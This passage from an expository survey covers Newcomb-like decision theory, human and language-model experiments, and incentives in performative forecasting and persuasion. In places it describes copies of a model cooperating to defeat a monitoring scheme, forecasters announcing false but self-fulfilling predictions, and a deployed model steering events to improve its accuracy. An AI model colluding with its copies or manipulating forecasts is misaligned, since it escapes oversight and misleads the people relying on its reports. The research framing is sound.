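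Sjölander complains more generally that writers claim one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. He proposes measuring how well people would do if education or policy made everybody in a population follow the theory. This makes the comparison precise. But it shows which theory would be best to teach people, and an agent who already sees a million dollars in front of her may reasonably think she faces a different question.

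### Graphs with a node for the decision rule

FDT departs from CDT in two ways, which MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to separate. In an ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem, a variable such as the chooser's predisposition explains why her act matches the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues replace the predisposition with a node for her decision rule, which specifies how she would act on each possible observation. One path runs from this rule to her act, and another runs from it through the predictor's method to the forecast.

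The agent uses the graph differently under each theory. Under CDT, she sets her act directly, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the act and leaves the forecast unchanged. Under EDT, she treats the act as evidence of her rule, and so of the forecast. Under FDT, she sets the rule, which changes both the act and the forecast, and she evaluates the rule without taking her present observations into account. Theories with both of these features are called "updateless".

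FDT's other departure is its logical notion of causation. If two agents have the same source code, changing the rule that the code produces changes it for both of them. This matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two such agents. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, that agent receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. Combining the two features gives six theories.

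| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | take one | take both | cooperate |
| CDT | take both | take both | defect |
| FDT that uses observations | take one | take both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | take one | take one | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | take one | take one | defect |
| FDT | take one | take one | cooperate |

In both box problems, updateless CDT recommends the same act as FDT, so FDT's advice there doesn't require logical causation. They disagree only about the twin problem. A causal theorist can object that updateless CDT already concedes too much, because by the time the chooser deliberates, the rule the predictor examined is as settled as the contents of the box.

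Updateless EDT gives the same recommendations as FDT in all three cases. It also recommends refusing to pay the sender of the termite letter, since a policy of refusing has the lower expected cost and choosing it is no evidence of termites. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it needs only correlations and seems to differ from FDT only on disputed problems such as the smoker's gene. Using it instead of FDT would avoid the objection about impossible mathematics, but not the one about the blackmail victim, because a policy of refusing still does better on average.

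The graphs also show a flaw in some descriptions of the transparent boxes. If the predictor forecasts whether the chooser will take one box, she can adopt the rule of taking one box only when the million is missing. Any forecast will then be wrong. On the graph, the forecast and the act would each depend on the other, creating a loop. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making forecasts depend on the chooser's rule, so their predictor forecasts what she would do if she saw a full box.

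Similar issues arise for AI systems that learn by trial and error. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, by Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), studies environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its acts. They cite a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that agents which learn the value of each act can settle only on ratifiable policies in such environments, and may never settle on the best one. Their own small prototype judges its options by the worst result it considers possible. They report that it finds the strategy that earns the highest reward in Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist could accept that this policy earns the most and still deny that one-boxing is rational once the boxes have been filled.

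## How people and language models choose when told they have been predicted

Nozick reported that the friends and students he asked about Newcomb's problem divided almost evenly, and that each half thought the other was just being silly. In larger surveys, the public also splits almost evenly, with one-boxing slightly ahead. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both boxes. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, about 39 per cent favoured two-boxing, more than gave any other answer. In an earlier round, 31 per cent favoured two-boxing and 21 per cent one-boxing, while 47 per cent gave some other answer.

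We can use figures like these to test the claims about people that writers on both sides have relied on, such as Nozick's guess that nobody would take one box from a predictor that was right only 60 per cent of the time. The figures can't show which theory is right, because a causal theorist can say that half the public is mistaken, and an evidentialist can say the same of the philosophers.

### An experiment with real money

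*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies with 1,305 participants in all. In three of them, participants chose between taking only Box B and taking both Box A and Box B, and kept the money inside. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. In the main condition, participants were told that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. They were also told that nothing they did could now change the contents, but not how accurate the AI was.

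No real prediction took place. In Study 1, for example, the program always "predicted" one-boxing, so Box B always held $3 in the AI condition, and anyone who took only that box left with $3 instead of $4. The studies therefore measure what people do when they think an AI may have predicted them, not how well one-boxing would pay against a predictor with actual skill.

The comparison groups were told that a random device had determined what was in Box B. In half of Study 2, participants also interacted with the system before choosing. Those in the AI condition exchanged eight messages with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot was instructed to make them feel understood and to end by claiming to know what they would do next.

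| | One-boxing, "AI prediction" | One-boxing, random device |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| Study 2 (601 people), no interaction | 45.0% | 15.3% |
| Study 2, after interaction | 42.0% | 15.3% |

The chatbot made no detectable difference. Simply mentioning an AI prediction was enough.

Naito and Shirado summarize the effect in both studies with an odds ratio of 3.39. The odds of one-boxing are the share of people who one-box divided by the share who don't. In Study 1 these were 41/59, or 0.69, with the AI and 26/74, or 0.35, with the wheel, so the odds ratio was about 2.0. In Study 2 it was about 4.3. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale, with more weight on the larger study, gives 3.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.45 to 4.70. The share of people who one-boxed rose by less than the odds did, by a factor of about 1.6 in Study 1 and just under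 3 in Study 2. Pooling treats the studies as two estimates of a single effect, but they differ by rather more than chance would usually produce, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

In the comparison groups, a person's choice gave no evidence about the result of the random draw, so both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes. Between 15 and 26 per cent of people nevertheless took one. They may have misread the rules or felt like gambling, and some people in the AI condition probably did the same. One one-boxer in the AI condition reasoned as EDT advises, explaining that taking both boxes would normally be the safe choice, but that committing to Box B was the way to earn the most against a highly accurate AI. Several others said they had tried to outwit the AI. One of them expected it to predict a preference for the guaranteed dollar, and so did the opposite.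 If that guess about the prediction was correct, Box B should have been empty, and the participant was giving up a dollar for nothing. We therefore can't count everyone who took one box as an evidentialist.

According to Naito and Shirado, one-boxing lowered earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent. Both figures are based on the 42.9 per cent of people in the AI conditions who took one box. If Box B is always full, each of them gets $3 instead of $4, and average earnings are 10.7 per cent lower than if everybody had taken both boxes. If it is always empty, each of them gets nothing instead of $1, and average earnings are 42.9 per cent lower. This calculation holds the contents of the box fixed. Evidentialists object to that in an ordinary Newcomb problem, but they have no reason to object here, because the program is the lazy predictor again and the participants don't know that it is lazy.

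### What participants believed about the AI

In Study 2, after choosing but before seeing the result, participants estimated how often the system's prediction would match the choice they had just made if they played 100 times. The average estimate was about 62 in the AI conditions and about 50 in the others.

With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above 1/2 + $1/(2 × $3), or two thirds. At 62 per cent, the average belief, one-boxing is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 and two-boxing is worth 0.38 × $3 + $1 = $2.14, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Yet more than 40 per cent of people took one box, even though the prizes favoured one-boxing much less than Nozick's did. His guess about a 60 per cent accurate predictor looks wrong, although some of these people must have believed the accuracy was higher than 62 per cent.

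One-boxers did not rate the AI's accuracy significantly higher than two-boxers did, so belief in its accuracy does not seem to be all that separated the two groups. Naito and Shirado suggest that what they call internal coherence also matters. This is a person's belief that she will act as she now expects to. Someone may think that the AI has correctly foreseen what she is inclined to do, but feel free to do something else at the last moment. Doing something else would then give her no evidence about the forecast, so she would take both boxes. Her position is much like that of the deliberator in the tickle defence.

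They tested the idea by fitting several mathematical models to the choices. A model that mixes causal and evidential calculation fitted best, but only slightly better than a purely evidential model (713.0 against 716.0, where lower is better). A purely causal model scored 729.2. It was bound to fit badly because it gives every participant the same probability of one-boxing, so it can't account for the difference between the AI and random conditions. In the mixed model, the estimated weight on evidential reasoning was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 without it, but these estimates were so uncertain that the probability of a real difference was only 83 per cent. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that an AI label makes people more likely to take one box, but much weaker evidence that it does so by making them reason as evidentialists.

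The results are also relevant to Neal's predictor, which sorts people by ordinary attributes and works only if some groups one-box more often than others. Naito and Shirado found no association between one-boxing and participants' sociodemographic characteristics or their beliefs about free will. The only traits associated with it were a greater appetite for risk and, more surprisingly, greater knowledge of AI. This makes it somewhat less likely that a predictor could work from birthplace and education. But samples of a few hundred people can't rule out small differences between groups, and with a million dollars in the opaque box, small differences would make EDT and CDT disagree.

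Study 3 replaced the boxes with everyday stories. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer the participant a job, based on a prediction about whether she will go to interviews elsewhere. She must now decide whether to accept an interview with a second company. Across three such stories, participants gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7 per cent of answers when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6 per cent when a human expert had, and 10.6 per cent when there was no prediction, so the effect isn't limited to AI. These answers were hypothetical, though, and some participants mentioned other considerations, such as not wanting to work for a company that hires this way.

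### Five rounds against a fixed forecast

The 201 people in Study 4 played five rounds, and after each round they saw the forecast, their own choice and the payoff. The program forecast one-boxing every time for about half of them and two-boxing every time for the rest. Participants didn't know that the forecasts were fixed.

The share of one-boxers hardly changed when the forecast was always one-boxing. When it was always two-boxing, people who took only Box B kept finding it empty, and the share fell to 30.6 per cent by the fifth round, still twice the 15.3 per cent who one-boxed with a random device in Study 2.

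As a result, the program's accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7 per cent in the first round to 59.2 per cent in the last, although the program had not changed. Almost all the improvement came from people forecast to take both boxes, about 69 per cent of whom were doing so by the end. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The people who switched to taking both had a good reason, since a box that has been empty several times is probably empty again, and taking both is then better under either theory.

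The program's accuracy rose, but its forecasts still did not distinguish the people in a group who would take one box from those who would not, so the rise was not a sign of growing skill. Participants' own estimates of the program's accuracy stayed at about 58 per cent throughout, even though by the final round most people in one group had seen its forecasts come true more and more often. A predictor's record can improve because people respond to its past forecasts, which is another reason to ask how the predictor works before using its record as a conditional probability.

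### What language models say they would do

Researchers can compare language models' answers to hundreds of Newcomb-like problems. The main test of this kind is DTBench, which a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, describes it as 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld.

The benchmark has 407 capability questions with objectively correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a given story. Random guessing scores 40 per cent on them. A second expert checked every answer, and the benchmark's paper estimates that the highest achievable score is at or close to 100 per cent. The other 130 questions are about attitudes, such as whether the model recommends one-boxing. These have no agreed answers, so researchers record how often the model's choice matches EDT's recommendation.

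Oesterheld and his colleagues found in 2024 that models with higher capability scores tended to favor EDT on the attitude questions. In 2026 the researchers reported that this relationship had become almost perfect among Anthropic's models, with a correlation coefficient (r) of 0.97 between capability on DTBench and rejection of CDT's answers. An r of 0 means two quantities have no linear relationship, and an r of 1 means they lie exactly on a rising line. The correlation was 0.55 for OpenAI's models and 0.8 for all companies' models together. Leaving out Anthropic's models lowered the overall figure only to 0.78, so they are not responsible for the general trend.

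The figure of 0.97 is limited evidence that capability moves models towards EDT, because rejection of CDT was just as strongly correlated with release date among Anthropic's flagship models. Successive models from one company share much of their training data and methods, and anything that changed steadily from one to the next would produce a similar correlation. The cause could be capability or something else that Anthropic has gradually changed.

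Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, confirms the pattern in the company's recent models but gives no correlation coefficient. Anthropic used the DTBench questions, so any flaw in them would affect its result too. It also found that both capability and agreement with EDT rose when a model had more computing time to think before answering. The DTBench researchers looked for an effect of thinking time in the newest models, but their results were too noisy to say much. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, lists no decision theory evaluation.

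A model can agree with EDT on these questions without following it, because functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer as EDT to most of them. Anthropic suggests that its models may be moving towards FDT. It examined 102 answers in which Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT instead, and it chose that answer in 10.

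One of these cases was a version of the termite letter, with a scandal in place of the termites. Mythos 5 refused to pay, as FDT recommends, but it also named the paper the problem came from and noted which answer the paper treats as correct. This answer may show what the model has read more than how it would act if it received such a letter. Anthropic says that the model's awareness of being tested might explain some of the pattern.

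Cooper found a different pattern in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. It departed from EDT's answer on 17 questions, not counting some with obvious complications. In Cooper's judgement, EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the 17, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the departures. On one question with the structure of the smoker's case, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT recommends smoking, and so does EDT if one accepts the tickle defence.

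Cooper also pointed out that 16 of the model's partly non-EDT responses were to "confounded" questions, which ask about something besides which act to choose. In an example from the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an assistant checking a machine learning program for Alice notices that it will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But a committed evidentialist might also say no, because Alice asked only whether the program would behave as desired, and she may not object to such an agent. Confounded questions probably make Opus 4.7 look less favourable to EDT than it is.

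### Why capable models might favour one-boxing

All models may lean towards EDT to the same extent, with the more capable ones making fewer mistakes in applying it. The researchers who built the benchmark tested this by comparing a model's attitude on each story with its score on capability questions about the same story. If this fully explained the trend, a model's general capability would not have helped predict its attitude after accounting for that score. It did help, so at least part of the trend needs another explanation.

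The other proposed explanations are largely speculation. Anthropic may have trained its models on more text from the online communities where one-boxing and FDT are popular, and other companies may have trained theirs on Claude's output. Human raters may have rewarded answers that sound cooperative. Models may also express the view they predict their developers or professional philosophers would want. Some people think that one-boxing is correct and that better reasoners are more likely to see this.

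A correlation isn't enough to support that last suggestion. The capability questions test whether a model can identify what each theory recommends, and a philosopher can do this perfectly and still take both boxes. Philosophers tend to favour two-boxing while the strongest models tend to choose one-boxing, so an appeal to expert opinion could support either side. A new argument for EDT from capable models that causal theorists couldn't answer would be more persuasive, because we could assess the argument itself.

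Models' answers also change with the wording of the prompt. In one test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but only one when told in a single sentence to ignore what philosophers think and work out its own position. This suggests that its first answer at least partly reflected other people's opinions.

In an informal test in early 2026, seven models from different companies all chose one box when asked for their "personal" answers. When the tester asked whether they would change their minds if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. With these prizes, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than 99.95 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated values very close to these, but Grok still took one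 box, so it wasn't applying EDT to its own figures. The tester ran only a handful of prompts, some on accounts with stored preferences, so the answers show how varied the models' reasoning can be but not how often each model would give a particular answer.

### Training a model to defect against its copy

A model's stated opinion may not match what it does when something is at stake. Anthropic is interested in the subject mainly because of situations in which a model deals with copies of itself. Copies that follow EDT might cooperate without communicating, which could be dangerous if a developer relied on one copy to monitor another. The company also cites an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, could push models towards CDT because it selects acts that cause high rewards.

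Researchers tested this with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They trained it on prisoner's dilemmas in which the other player was a copy with the same instructions. If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

The training process sampled 16 attempts at each problem, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and strengthened those that did better than the group's average. Suppose that 8 of the 16 cooperate. Each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, and each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors. Their average scores are

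cooperate: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −0.07

defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07.

Training therefore makes defection more likely whenever some of the 16 attempts cooperate and others defect. If the model ends up always defecting, every attempt scores 0 instead of the 1 it would have scored if all had cooperated. The procedure compares the two acts against the same set of opponents, much as CDT compares one-boxing and two-boxing given the same box contents.

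After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory when asked an open question. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers changed from an option that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a dilemma against a twin, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 attempts after training and never before it.

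The Kimi result is good evidence that training in games can change what a model says about decision theory in the abstract. It is less clear that Kimi learned to reason causally. Much text associates CDT with defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so a model trained to defect may simply have come to favour CDT. The researchers also designed the training to produce the effect using as few resources as possible, and they don't know how strong it would be in the training that companies use. The result shows that at least one kind of game moves a model away from EDT, although some people had suggested that training in games with other agents could explain the general drift towards it.

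### Cooperation with a more or less similar player

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had models play a single prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was. The similarity score ran from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and in the basic version they didn't tell the models what it was based on. They tested nine models, ten times at each score.

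Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine defected at a score of zero, cooperated more as it rose, and always cooperated once it reached a level between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, in 70 per cent of trials, and less often at higher scores. GPT-4o seemed to choose more or less at random throughout.

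CDT recommends defection at every score, because the other player's choice doesn't depend on one's own. EDT's recommendation depends on what the score means. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1, and that if only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Let X be the similarity score, expressed as a probability that the two players make the same choice. Then

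V(cooperate) = X × 2 + (1 − X) × 0 = 2X

V(defect) = X × 1 + (1 − X) × 3 = 3 − 2X,

and cooperating is better if X is above 0.75. But X might instead be the probability that the other player copies one's choice, with a player who doesn't copy it certain to defect. Cooperating is still worth 2X, defecting is always worth 1, and the threshold falls to 0.5. Kundu and colleagues found both interpretations in the models' written reasoning, and the one in which a dissimilar player defects was more common. A switch to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent is therefore roughly what one would expect from models that reason evidentially but disagree about the meaning of the score.

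The written reasoning supports this reading. Kundu and colleagues had another language model search it for 17 kinds of justification. Arguments that similar reasoners will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96 per cent of cases. Concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent, so the models don't seem to have cooperated out of kindness. GPT 5.4 mini, by contrast, tended to describe the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, and defected even when the score was 100 per cent. The written reasoning in this study matches the choices well, although such reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why a model gives an answer.

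The models were much worse at judging whether a score was evidence of anything. In a further test, five of them were told the source of the score, such as moral dilemmas, a personality test, or a comparison of random coin tosses. Most cooperated about as often whatever the source. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores based on random noise. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but when the score was 100 per cent, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds. In the basic version of the test, three models had cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available.

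EDT doesn't recommend any of this. An agent who follows it should cooperate only if her own choice is evidence about the other player's, and agreement between two series of coin tosses doesn't make her choice evidence. Naito and Shirado's participants took one box more often because of an AI whose accuracy they knew nothing about, and these models cooperated because of a number that was no evidence of what the other player would choose. Both groups behaved as though they had seen a correlation between their own choice and a fact they couldn't influence, but they had only seen a label suggesting that there might be one.

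## Forecasts and reports as strategic messages

The predictors discussed so far kept their forecasts private and had nothing to gain from them. Many real forecasters announce what they expect, and their employers or developers reward them for being right. An announced forecast can influence the event it is about, in which case the event is not yet settled when the forecaster speaks. EDT and CDT both account for this influence, so they give the forecaster the same advice, which may be to announce something false.

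### A forecast that helps to make itself true

A common way to reward a forecaster is the quadratic score, or Brier score. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of p, its loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and a lower loss is better. When the event's true probability is q, the expected loss is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the forecast p is from the true probability q. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows q. If the forecast doesn't influence the event, q is fixed, and the forecaster does best by announcing p = q. A scoring rule that rewards honesty like this is called "proper".

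Suppose a website announces the probability that a petition will reach its target, and people are more likely to sign if they expect it to succeed. If the website announces p, the true probability of success becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after the announcement, which requires p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so p = 0.5.

| Announced p | True probability q | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
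|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The expected loss simplifies to 0.20 + 0.20p(1 − p), so the honest forecast of 0.5 has the worst expected score. A website that announces certain success is wrong by 0.2, but the announcement also makes the result easier to predict, which reduces the expected loss by more than the error adds. Announcing certain failure scores equally well. Naito and Shirado's fixed forecasts also became more accurate as people adapted to them. That effect was accidental, but a forecaster rewarded for its record has a reason to seek it.

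Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that happens has an infinite loss, so nobody would announce certain success. But the best announcement for the petition is still about 0.84 (or 0.16), which makes the true probability about 0.70 (or 0.30). Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that developers train large language models with a version of the logarithmic score. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which only one forecast is self-consistent and a different announcement scores better. If the forecast's influence is smooth and otherwise drawn at random from a broad class, the best announcement is almost certainly not self-consistent, unless it is exactly 0 or 1.

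The distortion is smaller when the influence is weaker. If announcing p gives the event a probability of 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6), the self-consistent forecast is 0.6, but announcing 0.675 gives the best expected Brier score. The event then has a probability of about 0.62, so the forecast is too high by about five percentage points.

Sometimes several forecasts are self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. In this example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the system has no reason under this score to prefer 0.1, which would probably save the bank. Their formula also implies that forecasting a run with certainty has a lower expected loss than any honest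 forecast. The run then happens with probability 0.946, so the expected loss is 0.054.

Economists once doubted that a correct public forecast was possible. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces the proof that such forecasts exist to two 1954 papers, by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, which used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem requires the probability of the outcome to depend continuously on the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the probability jump. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example in which it jumps. A government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur. Any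 forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1.

### Ways to remove the incentive to steer

When an event has only two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a suitable scoring rule can bring the expert's best announcement as close to the truth as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the stakes in such a rule must vary enormously, so an expert might face penalties of millions of dollars for errors near a probability of two thirds but only a few cents for errors near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the two-outcome case and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation.

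Another approach is to train the forecaster as if its announcements had no influence. It announces a figure, sees how often the event happens, and announces that frequency next time. If it starts at 1, its forecasts for the petition are 1, 0.8, 0.68, 0.608, approaching 0.5. This forecaster never compares what different announcements would bring about, so it has no incentive to steer the outcome. It can still do harm by accident. In the bank example, a first forecast slightly above 0.6 eventually leads to 0.9, and one slightly below leads to 0.1.

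A forecaster can also make conditional forecasts, such as "many cases without distancing, few with it". Both parts can be correct whatever the government decides, but the forecaster may gain by influencing the decision. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, which Boeken and colleagues adapt, one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25, and the decision maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for the better action and 0.25 for the worse one, the decision maker takes the worse one and the expected loss falls to about 0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because the decision maker never tries the better action.

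Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't solve this problem in general, and they describe two alternatives. The first is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. This requires the decision maker to put a value on each outcome. The second is to estimate the unavoidable uncertainty, q(1 − q), and subtract it from the loss. For the petition, that would leave a loss of 0.04 for announcing certain success and zero for the honest forecast. The estimate requires at least two outcomes observed under the same conditions, so the method doesn't work for an unrepeatable event.

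Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes using two forecasters and paying each its own score minus the other's. The decision maker believes the more favourable forecast about each action. If only one forecaster lies, saying 0.2 for the better action, the decision maker believes the other's honest 0.5 and takes that action. The liar's expected loss is then 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar finishes 0.09 behind. If both say 0.2, either can gain 0.09 by switching to 0.5. Hudson proves that in equilibrium, when neither forecaster can gain by changing its report alone, the decision maker takes the best action. The main proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments use a toy environment.

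The argument also assumes that each forecaster treats the other's report as fixed. Two copies of a model that reason evidentially might not. If each is certain that the other will make the same report as it does, it expects a score difference of zero whether it is honest or lies, so the contest gives it no reason to be honest. The copies also have no reason to collude, since their scores always add up to zero.

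Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to build a forecaster that is indifferent to the effects of its forecasts. It would learn from a fixed set of data, and its training would never reward it for those effects. It could still predict what would follow from announcing each forecast. If several forecasts were self-consistent, separate software would choose among them using explicit criteria that people could inspect. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* suggests reporting a set of values in such cases instead of choosing one.

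Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is low only if dangerous predictors are rare and training doesn't happen to favour them. Bengio and colleagues argue for both assumptions but don't prove them. They also state what data preparation must achieve but give no complete method for it. Hudson describes how the plan could fail even if nobody rewards steering. A model trained entirely on past events may try to improve its accuracy by influencing events once it is deployed and knows that it can.

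Some AI forecasters already have money at stake. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent traded with real money for a month on Kalshi, a prediction market. A trader can profit by changing other people's expectations as well as by being right, so a rule that rewards only accuracy would not account for all of the trader's incentives.

### Cheap talk

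A report can also be strategic when it has no influence on the fact it describes. Economists study this with models in which a sender knows the fact and a receiver, who doesn't, has to act. The sender aims only to affect what the receiver does. In cheap talk models, messages don't directly affect either party's payoff, don't bind anyone and can't be checked.

In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the sender and the receiver want similar but not identical things. Suppose a department head knows what budget her project needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every value is equally likely. The finance director wants to grant exactly that amount, but the department head wants 0.1 more, and both know this. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the budget granted and the budget that person wants.

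The department head can't credibly report the exact figure. If the director believed her, she would report 0.4 when she needed 0.3. The director would then learn to subtract 0.1, the department head would add more, and eventually the director could no longer infer what she needed from the number she reported.

Vague messages can survive. Suppose that she says "low" below some cutoff x and "high" above it. After "low", the director's best choice is the middle of the lower range, x/2, and after "high" it is (1 + x)/2. At the cutoff she must be indifferent between the two budgets, so her preferred amount, x + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

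x + 0.1 = (2x + 1)/4, which gives x = 0.3.

The director therefore grants 0.15 or 0.65. A department head who needs 0.1 would like 0.2, and she honestly says "low" because 0.15 is much closer to 0.2 than 0.65 is.

A third message is impossible with this bias. The same condition has to hold at every cutoff, so each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4. Three ranges would have lengths of L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if L is zero. If the bias is 0.25 or more, two messages are also impossible.

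| What the director learns | Director's average loss | Department head's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.083 | 0.093 |
| "Low" or "high" | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| The exact need | 0 | 0.010 |

The department head would also be better off if she could make herself believed, since her average loss is always 0.01 more than the director's. The two-message outcome isn't guaranteed. If the director ignores everything she says, she has no reason to make her messages informative, and if they are uninformative, he is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

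If senders want the same response whatever the truth is, their messages cannot convey any information, an outcome called babbling. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a model of two groups in conflict, where every kind of sender wants the other side to cooperate. The same reasoning would apply to AI systems that all wanted to be deployed. Safe and dangerous systems would both claim to be safe, so the claim would not help distinguish them.

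### Persuasion with a commitment

In Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of Bayesian persuasion, the sender also wants the same response whatever the truth is, but he succeeds because he commits to a way of producing and reporting evidence before he knows what it will show.

In their best-known example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out and has to report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works.

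A perfect investigation would lead to the conviction of only the guilty 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The results for 1,000 defendants are as follows.

| | Incriminated | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Innocent | 300 | 400 | 700 |
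| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Exactly half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor wins convictions in 60 per cent of cases, even though the judge fully understands the method and knows that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 per cent of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so the investigation does not help her.

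Without the commitment, the prosecutor would call every defendant guilty once he saw the results, and the judge would ignore him. He can persuade her only because he cannot change his report. Neither the judge in this model nor the finance director in the cheap-talk model commits to anything, and each does what seems best after hearing the message. If the judge could commit in advance to a stricter standard of proof, the prosecutor would have to investigate more carefully.

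### When the receiver can catch some lies

Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, add a detector that flags a false statement with a known probability and never flags a true one. The sender commits in advance to a reporting policy, which may include lies. A weak detector doesn't help the judge at all. Applying their formulas to the prosecutor gives these figures for 1,000 defendants.

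| Chance of catching a lie | Innocent people called guilty | Of these, caught | Not caught | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 25% | 400 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 50% | 600 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 57% | 700 | 400 | 300 | 600 |
| 80% | 667 | 533 | 133 | 467 |

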